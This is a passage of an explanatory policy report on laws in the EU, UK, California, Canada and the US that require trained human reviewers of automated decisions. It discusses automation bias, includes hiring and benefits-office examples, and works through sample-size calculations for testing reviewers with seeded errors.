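Under the AI Act, human review doesn't change whether a system is high-risk, but the strictest rules in several privacy laws apply only when nobody is meaningfully involved in the decision. This gives organisations a reason to have competent reviewers, though these privacy laws don't directly require a training course.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which some participants in the hiring experiment read about, has applied since May 2018. It covers solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Guidelines that European data-protection authorities finalised in 2018 require human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines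 are the authorities' interpretation of the law, while breaches of the regulation itself can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. The ruling made it harder to rely on a nominal reviewer. The Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package, but those changes were still under negotiation when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* appeared in July 2026.

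The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. The new rules allow more automated decisions, with safeguards such as a right to human intervention. They treat a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement.

The most specific advice on training comes from the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. Its guidance on AI discusses automation bias and recommends teaching reviewers how a system works, when and why it may be wrong, and roughly how often, so that they approach the output with healthy scepticism. It also advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers accept and reject the output. If reviewers routinely agree with it and can't show that they have assessed the cases, the regulator may regard the decisions as solely automated.

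A 2020 draft of that guidance went further. It suggested, among other controls, a "mystery shopping" exercise in which an organisation gives reviewers misleading data to see whether they disagree with the system when they should. This is close to a test with seeded errors, but it was not a legal duty. The regulator put its AI guidance under review after the 2025 Act passed.

Binding regulations from California's privacy agency, which took effect on 1 January 2026, include a test for human involvement in automated decisions. Businesses already using automated technology for significant decisions, including those on jobs and loans, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on that technology. These rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review it together with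 other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business whose reviewers meet this test, rather than merely clicking "approve", falls outside the rules on automated decisions.

### Duties on gig platforms and governments

The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders. It requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee automated decisions, with the competence, training and authority to override them. Platforms may not dismiss or punish overseers for doing this job, a protection that Article 26 of the AI Act lacks. A human must also make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

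The directive has been in force since December 2024, but member states have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. At least every two years, platforms will have to evaluate how individual automated decisions affect workers. These evaluations might reveal unfair suspensions that overseers missed, but the directive doesn't require platforms to calculate the share that overseers catch.

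Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments since 2020. It is a government policy rather than a statute, so departments answer to the Treasury Board, which issued it. Departments use a questionnaire to place each system at one of four impact levels. In the 2023 version, which the Treasury Board revised in 2025, Level II required documentation on how the system works. Level III added mandatory training courses for staff, and Level IV required recurring courses and a way to verify that staff had completed them. No level required departments to test whether caseworkers could spot a wrong recommendation.

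US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. People who operate these systems must have enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they followed this and other minimum practices. They must stop using a system that doesn't comply unless a senior official grants a waiver.

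The 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced gave automation bias as an example of a problem that training should address. The current training requirement appears to have dropped the example. It still mentions assessing operators but lets agencies decide what to assess. Some states have their own rules for public agencies. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) names Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among the states building frameworks that include human review.

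### The duties side by side

The table shows the position in October 2026.

| Rule | Status | Who needs training or competence | In what | Names automation bias? | Must anyone show that reviewers detect errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Applies, amended July 2026 | Staff and others who use AI on an organisation's behalf | AI literacy suited to their role | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Overseers, whom the provider must enable | Limits of the system, interpreting, overriding and stopping it | Yes | No set test, but the design must allow effective oversight |
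| AI Act, Article 26 | Same dates | Overseers, whom the deployer appoints | Whatever is necessary for oversight | No | No |
| GDPR guidelines | In use since 2018 | Reviewers, if a decision is not to count as solely automated | Competence to change the decision | No | No, but their involvement must be meaningful |
| UK law and guidance | Law in force since February 2026, guidance under review | Reviewers, on the same principle | How the system works, and when and how often it errs | In the guidance | No, but the guidance advises monitoring how often they disagree |
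| California regulations | In force, with compliance on automated decisions due by January 2027 | Reviewers, if the business wants to fall outside the rules | Interpreting and using the output | No | No |
| Platform Work Directive | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | Platform staff who oversee automated decisions | Oversight and overriding decisions | No | No, but platforms must evaluate effects on workers |
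| Canadian directive | In force, revised in 2025 | Federal staff, depending on impact level | Design and function of the system | Not in the 2023 training rules | Not in the 2023 training rules, which checked completion |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | In force since April 2025 | Operators of high-impact AI in federal agencies | Interpreting and acting on output, managing risks | Apparently not, though its predecessor did | Assessment required, but no set measure |

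None of these rules sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or requires employers to report how often reviewers overturn correct outputs. The UK guidance comes closest, recommending that organisations monitor how often reviewers disagree with the system, but that rate doesn't show which disagreements were justified.

### An employer that ranks job applicants

Suppose a furniture maker in France has 400 employees and a turnover of €80 million. It buys software that ranks job applicants, and a recruiter uses the ranking to decide whom to interview.

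The software is high-risk because it is for recruitment. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives nearly the same example, in which a manager's approval of the final hire doesn't lower the risk level. The furniture maker is a deployer as long as it uses the product as sold. If it put its own brand on the software or modified it substantially, it would become the provider and also take on the duties in Article 14.

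The same could happen if the company used a general-purpose chatbot to sift CVs, because this would turn a system that was not high-risk into one that is. The chatbot's maker would then have to tell the company about known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. In that case, the company would have a provider's obligations but little of the information needed to meet them.

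Article 4 already requires the company to support the AI literacy of its recruiters, including any from an outside agency. The GDPR also requires it to examine who reads the applications. If 300 people apply and the recruiter opens only the top 30, the software has arguably rejected the other 270 by itself. Either someone with the authority to change the ranking would have to consider the lower-ranked applications too, or the company would need a lawful basis for the automated rejections and safeguards for the applicants.

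The company should also ask the provider when this model first went on the market and whether the provider plans to redesign it. If the model went on the market before 2 December 2027 and its design doesn't change significantly afterwards, Article 26 won't apply. If the company can't confirm this, it would be wise to prepare to comply by that date.

The company would start its preparation with the provider's instructions for use, which should describe the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that affect it, and the oversight measures. A provider that knew of a flaw like the unrecognised "Magister" title in the hiring experiment should disclose it in those instructions, and the company could then tell its recruiters which applications to read in full.

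The company would next name the recruiters who oversee the ranking. They need to know enough about the vacancy to judge an applicant without the software, and they need permission to interview someone it ranked 200th. The Act prescribes no syllabus or number of training hours, but the five abilities in Article 14 make a reasonable course outline. The company would also have to give the recruiters enough time, since someone with ten minutes for 300 applications would hardly have the necessary support.

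The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the company to inform employees who apply for promotion, and their representatives, before using the software on those employees. The company must also tell outside applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. It must keep any system logs it controls for at least six months and monitor how the system performs. If it has reason to think that normal use puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must stop using the software and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the national authority.

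A town council hiring with the same software would have two duties that the furniture maker does not. Before first using the software, the council would have to assess its effect on applicants' fundamental rights, describe in the assessment how human oversight will work, and send the results to the national authority. It would also have to check that the software is in the EU's database of high-risk systems, and could not use it otherwise. A private company that provides public services would have to do the assessment but not the database check.

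If an inspector came, the furniture maker would need to show who oversees the ranking, what training they have had and what authority they hold. The Act doesn't specify the form of these records or require a test of whether the recruiters notice a wrong ranking. The maximum fine for breaking Article 26 would be 3% of the company's turnover, or €2.4 million. Before the Omnibus, the maximum would have been €15 million, because the company was too large for the lower ceiling.

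## What can a legal duty to train reviewers achieve?

The furniture maker's recruiters could attend a course and still miss every wrong ranking. Whether a duty to train them protects job applicants depends on an argument that lawmakers rarely spell out. This argument holds that reviewers defer to automated systems because they don't know how the systems fail or how easily people come to rely on them. Training is supposed to give reviewers this knowledge, so that they catch more errors and fewer people suffer from wrong decisions.

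### Testing the argument

Lack of knowledge only partly explains why people defer to automated systems. The airline pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning could explain afterwards why the warning alone was not enough to justify doing so.

Training teaches people something, but not always what reviewers need to know. The Estonian students who read about ChatGPT's limits felt better informed about how it works, but not significantly better informed about those limits.

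Reviewers who know about automation bias sometimes catch more errors. Skitka's lesson on automation bias led students to follow fewer wrong directives, but an experiment with airline pilots was too small to show whether professionals would benefit as much.

Even then, the people affected benefit only if reviewers don't overturn too many correct decisions. If 2% of a system's outputs are wrong and both kinds of mistake do equal harm, a rise of about 0.4 percentage points in the false rejection rate cancels out a 20-point gain in detection.

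The evidence supports only the weaker claim that some kinds of training help some reviewers catch some kinds of error. If a law requires "training" without specifying the kind, organisations can comply by providing training that doesn't help.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some stressed that officials could use their own discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies expect, because they tend to override algorithms at the wrong times, explanations can make them trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persists after training.

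On training, Green relies on Parasuraman and Manzey's review and early work by Skitka's group, which can't rule out a useful effect. He also accepts that training can ease automation bias, and wants researchers to evaluate the training that agencies already give.

His other objection, that oversight can make a bad system look acceptable, would stand even if training worked perfectly. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. Green finds this circular, because there is no reason to show judges a score that can't change the sentence, and if it can, the court's worries about its accuracy remain. Better reviewers also wouldn't address objections to a system's purpose, such as police surveillance by face recognition.

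The AI Act also sets requirements for the accuracy of high-risk systems and the data behind them, so it doesn't rely on reviewers alone. Green's proposal goes further than the Act. A government agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show by experiment that people can oversee it, and get approval from the public or an elected body. The experiments would start with laypeople and then move to the officials who would use the system. An agency that relied on training would therefore have to show that the training worked before it bought the software. That would be a heavy burden for a small town council, unless councils could share results.

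### A duty that is hard to enforce

The AI Act requires providers to enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias, the only psychological bias it names. A provider could treat this as a duty to put a notice in the manual, but Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also think deployers should share the duty because, as employers, they control causes of the bias, such as workload, that providers can't.

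An inspector can easily see whether an employer held a course, but not whether reviewers can now catch errors. Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance consultancy and so has a commercial interest in the subject, calls such procedural evidence a poor proxy for the ability Article 14 demands in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. He cites a study of 40 clinicians who looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors made with AI assistance. In this crossover study, the same clinicians worked both with and without the AI, a comparison that a court examining one misread scan does not have. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the working conditions, for instance by checking time stamps for decisions made too quickly.

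People also sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, a provider's fairness standard requires hiring software to select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer could report this as unfair, or could reasonably point out that one more woman would have made the rates equal. Testers can't use seeded errors to assess a reviewer's judgement in such cases, because they need errors that everyone would recognise.

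Laux and Ruschemeier also see a risk of overcorrection. Because the Act mentions only the tendency to rely too much on a system, a provider has a reason to make overseers suspicious of it. This would harm the employer and the people affected when overseers overturn correct decisions. They suggest that technical standards should refer to the current state of research, perhaps through a checklist that psychologists have verified. The most thorough option would be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect little support for requiring this of every high-risk system.

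### Necessary but not sufficient

Many defenders of training would agree with much of this criticism. In the paper that contrasts Patriot and Aegis crews, Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users together with consistent design and regular reviews of an organisation's policies. As an example of what can happen without such standards, they describe Tesla's recall of two million cars in December 2023 because drivers could misuse a steering feature. Tesla's remedy was a software update with more alerts and an optional written summary, but it included no training or certification. The case shows that a company may leave training out if nobody requires it, but it doesn't show that training would have prevented crashes.

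*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists training with cases known to be wrong as one of five principles for oversight. The others include a clear role, information at the moment of decision, and the authority to override without damaging one's career. A course can't give reviewers that authority or the time to use it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that AI agents can act faster than people can review their actions, until people approve them by reflex.

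Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents gradually erodes the skills it requires. They propose training in critical evaluation, regular practice at the job without AI, and known errors planted in an agent's output. A reviewer who missed a planted error might get a break, a different task or more training. These are proposals, not trial results. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well without becoming better overseers.

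The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similar position. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that adding a person doesn't by itself ensure better outcomes and shouldn't be a way to deflect accountability. Its more practical *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes exercises based on known failures, planted anomalies to measure how reviewers respond, and a maximum workload per shift. It also states, as Green does, that a system that needs frequent human correction has a design problem and shouldn't be used until someone fixes it.

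The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance. It suggests measuring the error detection rate and how often operators override the system, but not how often they overturn correct outputs. This is a serious gap because an institution could improve both figures by making its staff more suspicious. France's data protection authority, CNIL (2024), warns that people can worsen outcomes by rejecting a system's suggestions on principle as well as by accepting them blindly.

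### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the operator closest to a failure, who takes the blame for a system they barely control. This protects the technology and the organisations that chose it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a face-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but the department's leaders chose to give them a system that, by the chief's own admission, was wrong 96% of the time.

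A record of training on automation bias could have made the detective's position worse, because the department could have used it as proof that he knew better. But a training record can also be fair evidence that an organisation took care. Suppose a department taught its detectives never to arrest anyone on a match alone, gave them time to look for other evidence, and checked that they followed the rule. A detective who then ignored it would deserve more of the blame.

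An attendance sheet shows only that someone heard a warning. To find out how well people in that job can catch errors, an employer can plant some deliberately and record the reviewers' scores. If trained reviewers miss 40% of a certain kind of error, a manager can't easily call one such miss careless, and would also have to explain why the organisation had no other safeguard against an error it knew its staff often missed. This gives employers a reason not to collect scores, and they don't have to if attendance sheets satisfy the law.

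A regulator could reduce the problem by asking for group results and barring employers from using individual scores to discipline staff. The EDPS checklist is consistent with this approach, since it says failures should lead to "systemic reviews, not scapegoating".

It is uncertain how much a training record would help an employer in court. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025. Bauer notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive still stands, and that member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it. But that directive covers defective products, so a claim that an employer was careless in its oversight would mostly fall under national law. Under data-protection law, a training certificate is no defence if reviewers merely approve what the system produces. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data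 protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines under which an organisation can't escape the rules "by fabricating human involvement".

### A programme the evidence would justify

Suppose a benefits office has 40 officers who review a system's decisions on claims, and 2% of those decisions are wrong. The office knows from past cases that the system sometimes misreads a payslip, applies the wrong rule, or fails to flag a missing document. The table sets out a training programme for these officers and separates what researchers have tested from what is inferred.

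| Part of the programme | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of each kind of failure | Practice with missed alarms did not protect students against false diagnoses | Covering every kind protects against every kind |
| Practice with feedback | Students who saw an aid fail in practice handled some later failures better | Feedback on wrongly rejected outputs keeps officers from becoming too suspicious |
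| A test on seeded errors that officers have not seen before | Airports use fictional threats to measure how well screeners detect real ones | The method works for people who review recommendations |
| A count of false rejections | Some lessons led students to reject more correct outputs | Showing officers their count improves their judgement |
| Repeat tests after three months and a year | A game reduced other biases for up to 12 weeks | Training against automation bias lasts as long, or refreshers restore it |

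No experiment has tested the whole programme. The case for it is that each part addresses a weakness found in at least one study. Repeat tests, for example, would show whether officers become less alert as they get used to the system. Spatola reports that people grew more reliant on AI that gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors.

During practice, officers would write down what a payslip shows before comparing it with the system's figure. The trainer would also tell them that errors are rarer at work than in practice. Both steps are inferred. The office would need new examples after each major software update.

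### How many errors a test needs

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose effectiveness needs direct evaluation, like any other part of the process. For the benefits office, this means comparing officers who have taken the course with officers who are still waiting for it. Suppose the course raises the detection rate from 60% to 80%. The number of errors that each group must judge for the test to detect this is

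n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2)]² / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 81.1

This rounds up to 82. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 0.7 is the average of the two detection rates.

At an error rate of 2%, the office would need about 4,100 ordinary cases to get 82 errors for each of the two measurements. Someone would also have to decide all of those cases again to find out which outputs were wrong, which isn't necessary when the errors are seeded.

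Seeded errors shorten the test only if they are more common than real errors. With one seeded error in 50 cases, each group of 20 officers still has to review 4,100 cases, or 205 per officer, which takes about four days at 50 cases a day. With one in ten, 41 cases per officer would be enough. But people miss fewer errors when errors are common, so the shorter test would probably overstate how well the officers catch errors in their normal work.

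The figure of 82 also applies only if every judgement is independent. If judgements by the same officer have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, each group of 20 would need about 125 errors.

These numbers are for judging a course, and a test of one person is much less reliable. Suppose an officer must catch at least eight of ten seeded errors to pass. An officer who catches 80% of errors in the long run would fail about a third of the time, and one who catches 60% would pass about one time in six. An employer shouldn't discipline anyone based on such a test.

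Measuring false rejections requires more cases but no seeding, since 98% of ordinary outputs are correct. Each group would have to review about 11,600 correct outputs to detect a rise in the false rejection rate from 1% to 1.4%, which would be enough to cancel out the gain in detection. Twenty officers would review that many in about 12 working days. The office would need to recheck only the outputs that officers had rejected, a few hundred per group.

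The furniture maker has only one or two recruiters, too few to run such a test. Its software provider could run one by preparing seeded cases and pooling results from hundreds of customers. Article 14 already lets a provider identify oversight measures for its customers to carry out, so regulators could encourage providers to do this without a new law.
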